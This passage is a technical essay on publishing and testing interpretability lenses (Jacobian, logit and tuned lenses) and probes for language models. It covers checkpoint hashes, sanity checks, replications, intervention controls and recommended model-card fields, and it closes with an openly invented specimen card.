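A program can catch many mix-ups if the lens comes with a record of the model it was fitted to. The simplest record is the revision, which solarkyle's card gives for all five models. Users can pass it to the function that loads the model and get the same files. But a revision identifies a state of one hub repository, so it doesn't help with a copy of the same weights under another account, or with a model that the user has compressed or fine-tuned.

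A hash, a short string computed from a file or a set of numbers, avoids this limitation because it depends only on the data. Changing a single number gives a completely different string. The Tuned Lens library can hash a model's unembedding, and contributors stored such hashes in the configuration files beside their lenses. These files are an early example of a sidecar, a small machine-readable file that records how a tool was fitted and how to apply it.

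The contributor levmckinney edited the sidecars of 28 lenses in *Remove broken unembeding hashes* and left 22 of them without a hash. The edit doesn't explain what was broken. Hashes of weights fail easily in general, because the same weights in 16-bit and 32-bit formats have different bytes and therefore different hashes, even though the model's output hardly changes.

A working hash of the unembedding can also miss the most common mix-up, which is between a base model and its fine-tuned version. After the edit, the sidecars for LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B contained the same hash, so a check would accept either model for either lens. If the entries are correct, the two models share an unembedding, which may partly explain why the tuned lens transferred so well between them. Fine-tuning often leaves the unembedding unchanged, for example when it trains only small additions to the layers. A hash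 of all the weights would distinguish the two models, and Hugging Face already computes a hash for every large file it stores.

Half of the 28 sidecars contain no revision, and eight contain neither a revision nor a hash. For those eight, a program can check only the model's name, vector length and number of layers. A base model and its chat version have the same vector length and number of layers, and a user may have saved either one under the same local name.

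*JLD* (2026), which uses a Jacobian lens on an image model to measure how different two pictures look, recommends storing a fuller record with the lens: the model checkpoint, the configuration, a list of the fitting images and the random seed. This record prevents mistakes only if the loading code or the user reads it.

The chat page in Ktangri's playground offers only lenses for the exact checkpoint it can run. It hides Neuronpedia's Gemma 4 lenses because using the chat version "would invalidate the fitted lens". That claim is too strong as a general rule, given how well the base lens worked on the later Olmo versions with the base model's unembedding. The restriction makes sense for a public chat page, where most visitors won't know about the problem, but in a research library it would block legitimate comparisons between checkpoints. A warning that the user can override would be better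 there, especially if the program saves the names of both checkpoints with the readings.

Revisions and hashes can confirm that the model is the right one, but they can't catch errors in the code, such as a layer number that is off by one or a normalisation applied twice. To catch these, the sidecar could include a test sentence and the words the lens should show for it, and the loading code could compare them with its own output. The expected words should come from the middle layers, since even a lens for an unrelated model can look right near the last layer.

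## Testing whether a published lens works

If a lens is published with a test sentence and the maker's readings for it, users can check that their loading code applies the lens as the maker did, but the maker's own readings may have been poor. Tests of the lens itself range from arithmetic that takes seconds to experiments that change what the model writes, and a lens can pass all the quick tests and still be useless.

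### Checking the code

The simplest check replaces the fitted matrix with the identity, which should make the Jacobian lens exactly equal to the logit lens. *JLence* reports no difference between the two readouts on four models. It also reports passing each model's final vector through the readout code and getting an exact match with the model's own scores. This second check catches normalisation that is applied twice and the omission of easily overlooked steps, such as the cap that Gemma 2 models put on their scores. Neither check uses the fitted matrix, so both would pass even if the published file contained random numbers.

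Finite differences test the matrix. The maker shifts the activations slightly in some direction $v$, forwards and backwards, runs the remaining layers $F$, and checks that

$$J_\ell v \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(h_\ell+\varepsilon v)-F(h_\ell-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}\right].$$

If the step $\varepsilon$ is too small, rounding errors dominate the result. On Gemma-2-9b, the smallest step in *JLence* gave a discrepancy of 33 per cent, which someone who tried only that step might wrongly attribute to a bug.

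Both sides of this comparison rely on the maker's definition of "layer 20", so they will agree even if that definition is wrong. To catch such a mistake, the maker needs someone else's lens or code. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* at first captured the vector entering a block instead of the one leaving it, yet the result matched a published lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96, which the maker describes as close enough to look like noise. After this and three other errors were fixed, the similarity was 0.9984 across 12 concept words. The *Silent Dissent* team used a stricter test, running its own code and the reference code on the same model. Near-perfect agreement in that test rules out a difference in convention.

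Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high for a bad match, because much of what the matrix does in every transformer is pass the vector through unchanged. A randomly initialised Olmo model scored 0.509 against the fully trained one. The Olmo lens's maker therefore subtracts the unchanged part first, comparing $(J-I)^\top v$ instead of $J^\top v$, which lowers the random model's score to 0.008. A similarity figure on a model card is of little use unless the card states which of the two comparisons its maker used.

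### Known answers and layer curves

A known-answer prompt is the first test that involves meaning. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Between layers 18 and 26, the lens showed "Italy" and "Italian" in English and Chinese. At layer 27, its top words included "currency", "euros" and the Chinese word for euro. The references to Italy are more informative, because "Euro" was already among the model's top next words and even a poor lens tends to show those near the final layer.

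Running the logit lens on the same activations takes almost no compute and shows whether the fitted matrix has added anything. *JLence* includes this comparison for a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers and didn't detect it until about layer 22. The Jacobian lens did much better here, but the result isn't good evidence of two-step reasoning, because the Eiffel Tower is directly associated with Paris and the model needn't identify France first.

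A lens's maker can also easily pick a single prompt because the lens works on it. If they try ten riddles and publish the best result, they have shown only that the lens works sometimes.

The Qwen3-8B card gives layer curves for agreement and kurtosis, averaged over 32 prompts. Agreement is how often the lens's reading matches the model's own prediction. Kurtosis is higher when a few words score far above the rest.

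| Layer | Kurtosis | Top-word agreement (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.26 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 21 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 24 | 1.27 | 7.5 |
| 27 | 1.61 | 14.4 |

Low agreement isn't a fault here, since "Italy" began to appear at layer 18, where the lens hardly ever matched the model's prediction. The agreement curves are better for spotting damage, because a sudden drop at one layer would suggest a corrupted or misnumbered matrix. Agreement should also reach 100 per cent at the last layer, as it did in *JLence*, but the Qwen3-8B file ends before that layer, so it can't be checked this way.

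The card's maker also uses the curves to suggest an informative band, layers 9 to 27, but these are all the layers in the file. The rule requires kurtosis of at least half its peak, which even the lowest value easily meets. It also requires top-word agreement of at least 0.5, which every layer meets if agreement is given in per cent but none meets if it is given as a fraction. The suggested band is therefore little help in deciding which layers to trust.

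A bigger problem is that the known-answer reading and the curves both come from a pilot lens fitted on 100 prompts, while the downloadable file is the full fit on 1,000. The maker discloses this on the card and advises users to repeat the tests. The final lens is probably at least as good, but it was merged from four runs, and tests of the pilot would not reveal a mistake in the merge.

Without running any prompts, publishers can also plot how similar the Jacobian lens's direction for each word is to the logit lens's at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that on Sonnet 4.5 the two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers. Their similarity then rose to about 0.7 over some 20 layers and approached 1 in the final layers. The curve may differ in other models, but a lens whose directions don't converge on the logit lens's by the final layers almost certainly has a bug.

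### Anthropic's evaluation set

The six kinds of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues wrote for Sonnet 4.5 are the closest thing to a standard test. For each prompt, testers know in advance which hidden concept the model should work out and at which position to look for it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to build a new set of prompts of the same kinds for Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic requested, describes how this went.

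| Prompt | Hidden concept | Lead over the logit lens, Sonnet 4.5 | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step question | The link between question and answer | Modest | Doubtful |
| Association | The unnamed theme of a passage | Modest | Low score, but related words ranked well |
| Foreign language | The English word for the concept | Substantial | Replicated |
| Arithmetic | An intermediate result | Substantial | Not replicated |
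| Rhyme | The word planned for the end of the next line | Substantial | Not replicated |
| Misspelling | The correct word | Substantial | Replicated |

The score for association was low because the new set accepted only one answer per passage, although many words can describe a theme. Nanda suspects that experimenter error or a weaker model caused the two failures. A poor score can come from the lens, the prompts or the model, and readers can't tell which from a table of results alone.

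A publisher can avoid some misleading test results by choosing prompts carefully. Nanda advises matching the difficulty of the question to the model, which must be able to answer without writing out its reasoning. If it can't, there may be no intermediate result for the lens to find. The concept being tested for must also be a single token in that model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on concepts of one to four tokens and found that it got sharply worse as the concepts got longer. A word that is one token for Claude may be two for Llama, so a publisher who reuses Anthropic's prompts should drop any whose concept is more than one token in the new model.

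The score for readings uses the best rank $r_i$ that the concept in prompt $i$ reaches at any layer. The share of prompts with $r_i \le k$ is called pass@k. Plotting it against $\log k$, up to some largest value $K$, and taking the normalised area under the curve gives approximately

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right).$$

If $K$ is 1,000, a concept that ranks first scores 1, one that ranks tenth scores 0.67 and one that ranks hundredth scores 0.33. Because the score comes from the best layer, a file that covers 31 layers has more chances to score well than one that covers nine, so a fair comparison should use only the layers that both contain.

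Nanda's group used the harmonic mean of the ranks instead, and the choice of measure can change which lens wins. Suppose one lens ranks half the concepts first and the other half 1,000th, while a second lens ranks all of them fifth. The first lens wins on harmonic mean (2 against 5, where lower is better), but the second wins on area (0.77 against 0.50). Someone looking for a clue in a single transcript would surely prefer the second, more consistent lens. A card that gives the raw ranks lets users choose the measure.

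The other two measures test whether the model uses the direction that the lens has found. The ablation effect is the change in the model's output after the testers remove that direction. The paper's text describes removing it at the position where the lens is read, but the results caption describes removing it at all positions. Anyone replicating the test would need to check the code to find out which was done. The ablation effect also doesn't measure whether the output changed in a sensible way.

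The swap test checks the direction. It measures how strongly the activation points along two concepts, exchanges the two amounts, leaves everything else unchanged, and counts how often the model's top answer becomes the one that fits the new concept. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in questions. Swaps between countries redirected the answer in 42 of 48 cases. Swaps between numbers never redirected it at normal strength, although the expected answer often appeared at double strength. So a lens may still work even if all its number swaps fail.

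Swap tests also need a comparison between swapping the hidden concept's direction and swapping the final answer's. On the multi-step questions for Qwen, swapping the final answer's direction always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. In that case, swapping France would also partly swap Paris, so a successful swap wouldn't show that the model used an intermediate step. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden concept's direction was clearly more effective in the relevant layers.

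### How the three lenses compare

On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens found hidden concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt, and the tuned lens came last. For a question about the colour of a planet, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" from earlier to later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and then "red", but produced fragments such as "vah" before layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. It found almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts, where the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token reveals nothing useful. On models of three sizes, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

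According to Nanda, most of the lens's lead over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions of the lens that count only the current token do just slightly better than the logit lens.

The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the next token. The tuned lens does best at every layer, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", arguing that the lens isn't supposed to anticipate the output. That is reasonable given the other results. But a lens that produced random words would also score badly, so a low score isn't evidence that a lens works. This defence applies only to a lens that has done well at finding hidden concepts, and nobody has tested most lenses on the hub for that.

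### The failed replication on GPT-2

The best-known negative result comes from an independent test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Its author wrote a new implementation, which passed the code checks. It matched the logit lens when the matrix was the identity, and its finite-difference error was below one part in a million. The author then fitted a lens on 30 sequences and used 60 new prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the word the model was about to output.

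The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, it was better by one rank, at around 220th place. Refitting on 150 sequences barely changed the results for the small model. Skipping more opening positions helped a lot, but the typical early-layer rank was still 408, compared with 1 to 43 for the logit lens.

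In one variant, which kept only the largest 1 per cent of the matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers because it favoured filler. Across all 60 prompts, it had only nine different top words, all of them commas, spaces and the like. Common words are often the right answer, so a lens that always shows them gets a decent rank whatever the input. Counting the distinct top words would expose this on any model. So would scoring each reading against the hidden concept from a different prompt, because a lens that ignores its input would do as well against that concept as against the correct one.

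The main result measures next-token prediction, a task on which Gurnee and colleagues also report that their lens underperforms. The test therefore confirms a known weakness on a much smaller model, GPT-2. It doesn't show that the lens fails to find hidden concepts in GPT-2, because the test didn't measure that.

Model size and family may also matter. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, again at predicting the model's own output. The Jacobian lens did better on the 7-billion-parameter version, where it agreed with the model's output 10.7 per cent of the time at layer 19, against 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. GPT-2 medium is smaller still, at about 0.36 billion parameters, and Belrose and colleagues had already found that the logit lens works reasonably well on the GPT-2 family.

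The GPT-2 study's other result is harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens is supposed to show what the model might output later, so the author also measured the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. On GPT-2 small, at layer 9, the Jacobian lens was worse at every distance by 8 to 9 nats, a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth, whereas the lens's description would suggest a gap that shrinks with distance. The gap was smaller on the larger model at every distance, although the author describes it as widening with model size.

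Anthropic's comparison covers only next-token prediction, so it doesn't address this. The choice of measure may explain the result. A lens that spreads its probability badly loses many nats even if it ranks the right word tenth, and many of the next five tokens will be words like "the" and "of" that nobody would use a lens to find. Repeating the test with ranks, and only for content words, would show whether the measure is a sufficient explanation. Until someone does, "words the model may say later" describes how the lens is computed and is not an established fact about its readings on small models.

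### Controls for experiments that change the model

The Minerva-7B study is the most carefully controlled intervention with a shared method. Davide and Collovà gave the model 125 prompts containing a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The model repeated the falsehood in 29 cases, and in 25 of those the lens still had the true answer among its top ten words. They removed the false word's direction from the activations as the model wrote its answer, then tried three other directions for comparison.

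| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 |
| True word | 0 of 25 | 12 |

Two people judged answers from the main and random conditions without knowing which was which. They agreed on whether the model had corrected itself in 84 per cent of the main condition's answers. In three cases, removing the false word's direction made the answer worse.

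The random direction is a weak control because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation has only about 1/64 of its length along a random direction, so removing that part barely changes the activation. The true word is a fairer comparison because the lens had already found it in the activation. Davide and Collovà argue that this condition disturbed the model about as much as the main one and so rules out disturbance as the explanation, but it changed 12 answers, while the main condition changed 22. The direction probably does matter, given 11 corrections against none. A control using a random change large enough to alter 22 answers would make the case much stronger.

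The researchers also checked that the procedure removes its intended target. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the true word's direction made the correct answer disappear in 99 cases, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction. The sentences stayed fluent except at the name. For example, the model wrote that the Mona Lisa was painted by "an Italian artist named Italian painter".

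Showing that the fitted lens was necessary requires a comparison with the logit lens, which none of these controls provide. Directions taken straight from the unembedding restored the same 44 per cent of answers. When the lenses were used for reading, the Jacobian lens found the hidden true answer in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21. All four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but the difference could be chance (exact test, $p = 0.125$). In those four cases, the answer ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, and a cut-off at 25 instead of 10 would have made the two lenses equal.

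A probe can fail this kind of test completely. Davide and Collovà's classifier for false premises was right 77 per cent of the time on new facts, but removing its direction corrected no answers. An accuracy figure on a probe's card is evidence that the information is present in the model, but users who want to steer the model with the probe need a separate test.

*JLence* avoided a false positive by including a control. Removing 40 of the lens's main directions from Gemma-2-9b-it cut performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 per cent, but removing a random set of the same size cut it by 31.8 per cent, so the drop is weak evidence that the model reasons with the lens's directions. Swaps on this model also needed a control. Exchanging France for China in the activations changed the answer about the capital from Paris to Beijing, as intended, but the same exchange on a question about Germany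 also produced Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. The direction for France seems to have represented something closer to "European country", and only a prompt that the swap should not have affected could reveal this.

### When a lens finds nothing

All these tests concern positive results. Showing that a concept is absent takes a further step, because a broken or badly placed tool also finds nothing. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from September 2026. The tool, which wasn't a lens, measured how much of a given direction lies within a small set of directions related to morality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

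Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction behind a model's refusals belongs to a set of moral directions, and included a positive control that scored each known moral direction after leaving it out of the set. At the last position before Olmo 3's reply, the known directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The null consisted of random directions with the same statistics as the model's activations, and 95 per cent of them scored below 0.557. The tool therefore couldn't distinguish a moral direction from a random one at this position, so a low score for refusal would not have been evidence that refusal lies outside the set.

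The cause was that activations at this position vary in few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many, from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the activations' principal axes:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension was 14.7 at this position and at least 40 at positions within the request. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction typically scores about $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ against a set of three. By this estimate, the moral directions did about as well as typical random ones. Reblitz-Richardson says they scored below random directions, but this overstates the result because the random score used for comparison, 0.557, is near the top of the random range. The conclusion that the tool is useless at this position still holds.

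The same precaution applies to lenses, although nobody seems to have published such a check for a lens on the hub. Before reporting that a model shows no sign of a concept, a researcher would run the lens on prompts in which the model must be using the concept, and check that the lens finds it at the same layers and kind of position. If the lens misses it there too, its failure to find the concept in the original prompts is not evidence that the model wasn't using it.

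Even a lens that passes can support only a narrow claim. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude past-tense sentences, the output of a tense probe shifted by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The lens presumably missed this information because the model wasn't disposed to say it. A concept's absence from the list is therefore at most evidence that the concept isn't in a form the model is ready to put into words.

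### Which results to publish with a lens

The most useful result a publisher can report is the lens's score on each of the six kinds of prompt, next to the logit lens's score on the same activations. The publisher should also report how many of the prompts the model could answer, the raw ranks, and a score against mismatched concepts. These tests take little computation compared with fitting, since each reading needs one run of the model and fitting needs thousands of backward passes per prompt. If the lens doesn't beat the logit lens, the publisher should say so, because many users would then be better off not downloading it.

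To show that the code works, a publisher needs to report only how closely it agrees with the reference implementation on a model that both can run. If that comparison isn't possible, the publisher can instead report the lens's similarity to a published lens after subtracting the identity. The known-answer reading is also worth including as a quick check for users.

Swap results matter most for lenses that people will use to alter a model or to argue that it reasons in a certain way. A swap test needs a prompt on which the swap should have no effect, and a comparison with swapping the answer itself. Publishers who can't run these tests should describe the lens as tested for reading only. It would also help to list the layers and kinds of position where the lens missed concepts the model was certainly using, since users can't tell a missed concept from an absent one.

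All of these tests have to use the file that users will download. They take little enough compute to repeat after a merge, a conversion to another number format or a corrected upload.

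## What a lens's card should record

A test result is only useful if readers can tell which file it belongs to and how the maker produced it. On the hub, this information goes on the model card, but lens makers have no common format for it. Neuronpedia's short card for its whole collection of Jacobian lenses names Anthropic's library as the code behind them and links to the online viewer, but gives no settings for any fit. The settings are in files beside the lenses. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* describes Neuronpedia's release format as including a fit configuration and tables of how the fit converged.

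### Six cards compared

The table compares six other cards: solarkyle's *jspace lenses*, senku21x's *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, Kameshr's *jspace lenses* (which include the Qwen2.5 lens fitted from random directions), anicka's Qwen2.5 lens, qbz506's *prabodha-lenses*, and a card that consists mainly of its maker's fitting script. "Files" means the card omits the information but points to a data file, script or code repository that should contain it.

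| Field | solarkyle | senku21x | Script card | Kameshr | anicka | qbz506 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stated | Stated | Files | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Model revision | Stated | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Corpus | Stated | Stated | Stated | Missing | Stated | Stated |
| Which texts from it | Files | Stated | Stated | Missing | Files | Stated |
| Number of prompts | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Files | Stated |
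| Passage length | Files | Stated | Stated | Missing | Files | Stated |
| Skipped positions | Files | Stated | Missing | Missing | Files | Files |
| Target layer | Files | Stated | Partly | Stated | Files | Stated |
| Precision | Stated | Stated | Stated | Missing | Files | Files |
| Version of fitting code | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Tests of the uploaded file | Files | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partly |

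None of the six cards gives the version of the fitting code. Senku21x's card comes closest by giving the version of PyTorch, the general library underneath. The missing version matters most where a maker relied on defaults. The script card, for example, doesn't set the number of skipped positions, so the lens has whatever the default was at the time. Readers can look that up only if they know which version of the code the maker ran.

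Anicka's card has just two sentences about the fit, but one of them names the script that produced the lens. Naming a script takes a maker a few seconds, and if the script is still available and unchanged, readers should be able to use it to fill six of the gaps in the table.

The most damaging gap is probably that Kameshr's card doesn't name the fitting corpus and mentions only 1,000 "diverse prompts". The card lists the lens file's entries, including the model's name, the number of prompts, the size of the corpus and the date of the fit, but the list has no corpus name. The comparison of English and Chinese lenses showed that the language of the fitting texts alone can change the top word for most activations.

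A long card can still omit basic facts about the fit. The very long card for *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* covers installation, fitting on several GPUs and the commands of an interactive viewer. It describes a trial fit with 20 prompts and a main fit with 1,000, and two kinds of input: maths questions cut to 128 tokens, and 1,024-token stretches of a model's worked answers. The card doesn't specify which combination produced the published matrices, and it identifies the model only by a folder on the maker's computer. The card for *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* gives more of this information in one sentence: 25 prompts from the Pile (a large public text collection), at most 128 tokens each, with the first four positions skipped and the second-to-last layer as the target.

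### Detailed cards that mislead

Senku21x gives the most complete settings of the six, but its test results are for the 100-prompt pilot lens, not the one that users download. The card warns about this twice, but the result files are in the same folder as the final lens, so someone who copies the folder to another site could easily keep the results and lose the warning. Storing the hash of the tested lens inside each result file would prevent this.

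The *prabodha-lenses* card seems to contradict itself. It gives the target layer for six lenses as the number of layers minus one, which is the final layer counting from zero, but warns that a lens aimed at the final layer is "structurally blind" to intermediate content. One of the six has "mid30" in its file name, which suggests an earlier target, since its model has 36 layers. Users would have to open the configuration files to find out what the maker did. The warning is also too strong, since senku21x's pilot lens targeted the final layer and still showed "Italy" for the country shaped like a boot.

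The same card doesn't make clear which texts were used to fit the lens, so someone trying to rebuild it would have to guess. The card describes 64 windows of 128 words from WikiText-2, chosen with seed 42, but it also says the lens was fitted on only 16 prompts of 128 tokens. The maker may have used the first 16 windows and cut each to 128 tokens, since 128 English words usually make more tokens than that.

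Test results can also look better than they are. The card for the DeepSeek Coder lens, in another repository called *jspace lenses*, describes the fitting code as validated against the reference, with cosine similarities from 0.66 to 0.98 depending on the layer. The comparison used Neuronpedia's lens for a much smaller model, Pythia-70m, so it tests the code and not the DeepSeek lens. A similarity of 0.66 is also weak evidence, since a randomly initialised model scored about 0.5 in the Olmo lens's raw comparison. These two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different models and layers.

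### Recommended fields

Users need some of the fields below to apply a lens, and others only to rebuild it or decide how far to trust it.

| Field | Needed to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and revision | Apply, rebuild | A lens for a different checkpoint can miss concepts |
| Source layers and how the maker counts them | Apply, rebuild | "Layer 20" can mean the vector entering or leaving a block |
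| Target layer, before or after the final normalisation | Apply, rebuild | The reading code must normalise exactly once |
| Precision of the fit and of the saved file | Apply, rebuild | Compressed weights give different activations and derivatives |
| Software version | Apply, rebuild | Defaults and file formats change |
| Corpus name, version, split, selection and seed | Rebuild | A corpus's name doesn't identify 100 passages from it |
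| Number and length of prompts | Rebuild | The number affects the error, and the length affects which effects count most |
| Chat template or raw text | Rebuild | A template adds tokens and changes the context |
| Skipped positions | Rebuild | The opening positions have unusual statistics |
| Estimator and aggregation | Rebuild | Random directions add error, and different averages give different lenses |
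| Test results for the exact file | Judge | A result for a pilot or another model may not carry over |
| Known failures | Judge | Users can't otherwise tell a missed concept from an absent one |
| Licence | Share | The model's licence may not settle the lens's |

The fields for applying a lens should also go in a sidecar file that the loading code reads, because many users will never open the card. Senku21x's repository has such a file, which, according to the card, is required to apply the lens correctly. The fields for rebuilding a lens can matter to ordinary users too. A user who doesn't know the corpus can still get a reading, but can't judge whether an English word at the top reflects the model or the fitting texts.

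The corpus needs the most detail. Solarkyle and anicka both name WikiText-103 without giving a split or selection, so two people could follow either card and fit on different articles. Senku21x lists how many documents each of the four parallel runs skipped, which identifies the selection as long as the corpus keeps its order. Makers tend to leave readers to infer from the corpus whether they used a chat template, but *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial with a lens that runs in the browser, specifies raw text without one. It also specifies a target taken before the final normalisation.

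*Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters* already includes a checklist for lens cards. Contributors have to give the model, its revision when available, the number of prompts, whether the fit converged, the software version, and any settings or corpus that differ from the default. Listing only the differences is enough because the software version identifies the defaults.

Convergence figures need some care. When a maker adds prompt number $n$ to a running average, the average moves by about $s/n$, where $s$ is how far a single prompt's matrix typically lies from the average, relative to the average's size. The error of the average is about $s/\sqrt{n}$. If the last relative change was $\delta$, then

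$$\text{error} \approx \delta\sqrt{n}.$$

Miru's software stops fitting when the change, averaged over ten updates, falls below 0.002. For the Qwen3-0.6B lens it stopped after 376 prompts, so that lens's error is around 4 per cent, not 0.2 per cent. The DeepSeek Coder lens had a final change of about 0.05 after 40 prompts, which suggests an error of around 32 per cent. These estimates assume that the prompts are independent and that no single prompt has a very large Jacobian.

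A more direct method is to publish the lens in two halves. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a lens for Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters. Its repository contains the merged lens and the two lenses it came from, each fitted on 125 different prompts. If $J_A$ and $J_B$ are equal halves, the merged lens has a relative error of about

$$\frac{\lVert J_A-J_B\rVert}{2\,\lVert J\rVert}.$$

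The card reports a median similarity of 0.997 between the halves at the same layer. Similarity scores can be misleadingly high, but anyone can download the halves and calculate the error for each layer. Per-layer errors are much better than a single figure because, as *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found, early layers can have much larger errors than late ones. Publishing the halves takes more storage, but fitting them takes no extra computation when two machines have shared the work anyway.

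*The Jacobian lens* is a good example of how to record test results. It reports scores on Anthropic's six kinds of prompt for its own lens, fitted on 100 WikiText prompts for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The command for repeating the evaluation names the lens file, so readers know which lens the scores refer to. The lens beat the logit lens on all six, including misspellings (0.781 against 0.432) and multi-step questions (0.530 against 0.262). On rhymes it scored only 0.039 against 0.031, and the page warns that neither lens picks up much there. Reporting only that the lens did better on all six would have given a false impression.

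Makers have less incentive to publish failures, but some do. The *prabodha-lenses* card reports that a check for whether steering had worked reached a balanced accuracy of only about 0.59 on 120 cases, where guessing would give 0.5, and advises against relying on the check alone. The maker of *olmo-3-7b-jlens* plans to mark which layers have passed validation and which are provisional. For a small model, a card should also mention results such as those in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, where the logit lens predicted the next word better than the J-lens at every layer of GPT-2 small.

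### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is fitted to labelled examples rather than a corpus, so its card should explain what the positive label means, who or what assigned it, and where the negative examples came from. The negatives matter because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups. A deception probe trained on deceptive conversations and honest encyclopaedia articles might only detect whether a text is a conversation.

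A probe's card should also give the threshold, the score above which the probe counts as having found the property, and the error rates at that threshold on examples it didn't see in training. The card for solarkyle's trivia classifier reports how well its scores rank wrong answers above right ones, but leaves users to choose the threshold. According to the card, the classifier works on other Gemma models only if users rescale each input by its average and spread on the new model, so they have to run a batch of questions before they can score any answers.

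The share of a probe's alarms that are correct depends on how common the property is, as well as on the probe's error rates. Suppose a probe detects 80 per cent of false answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. If half the test answers are false, 89 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if only 2 per cent of answers are false in use, just 14 per cent of its alarms are correct. The card should therefore give the share of positives in the test set.

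For an SAE, users need the width (the number of features in the dictionary) and the sparsity, usually given as the average number of features active at once. Google DeepMind's SAE card for the Gemma 3 4B chat model lists widths from 16,000 to a million and three ranges of sparsity, and refers users to each SAE's configuration file for the exact sparsity. It doesn't give the number of training tokens, which helps show whether a rare concept had a chance to get its own feature. It also omits the random seed, which matters because training again with a different seed can produce different features. The card's citation section contains only the placeholder "Paper link here".

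Other SAE repositories, such as Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small__res_fs98304-jb*, have a configuration file but no card. On Neuronpedia's website, the page for one Gemma Scope SAE lists the number of features, the data type and the place in the model that the SAE reads from. The page for another SAE from the same suite shows "No Configuration Found". Both pages also list 24,576 prompts from a version of the Pile. Neuronpedia used these prompts for its dashboards, but a reader could easily mistake them for the training data.

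### A specimen card

The card below is for an invented lens. The model, its developer, the corpus and all the results are made up.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Base model | example-lab/larch-7b-instruct, revision 4be19c07 |
| Source layers | Outputs of blocks 0 to 30, counting from zero |
| Target | Output of block 31, before the final normalisation. Normalise once after applying the matrix |
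| Precision | 16-bit model, 32-bit running average, 16-bit file (1.04 GB) |
| Software | jlens commit 91d0ae3, PyTorch 2.13.0 |
| Test sentence | "The animal that gives wool eats": expect "sheep" in the top five at layer 18, last token |
| Corpus | OpenPages 1.2, English, training split. First 400 documents after shuffling with seed 17 |
| Prompts | 400, each the first 128 tokens of a document. Raw text, no chat template |
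| Skipped positions | First 16 |
| Estimator | Exact Jacobians. Sum over target positions, then mean over source positions, then mean over prompts |
| Estimated error | 4 per cent at layer 20 and 15 per cent at layer 4, from two halves of 200 prompts |
| File tested | SHA-256 hash beginning 8c41d2, same as the download |
| Scores, with the logit lens's in brackets | Multi-step 0.48 (0.29), association 0.11 (0.06), foreign language 0.52 (0.30), arithmetic 0.40 (0.22), rhyme 0.05 (0.05), misspelling 0.74 (0.45) |
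| Prompts used in the tests | 212 of 260. The model answered the other 48 wrongly |
| Known failures | Mostly noise below layer 8. No better than the logit lens on rhymes. Not tested on conversations or with swaps |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 for the maker's own rights. The terms of the model and corpus may also apply |

The fit used raw text, although the model is a chat model. This is a legitimate choice, but users who want to apply the lens to conversations should know about it. The card therefore lists it under both prompts and known failures. A link to the raw ranks would let readers calculate other scores.

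### What surveys of the hub have found

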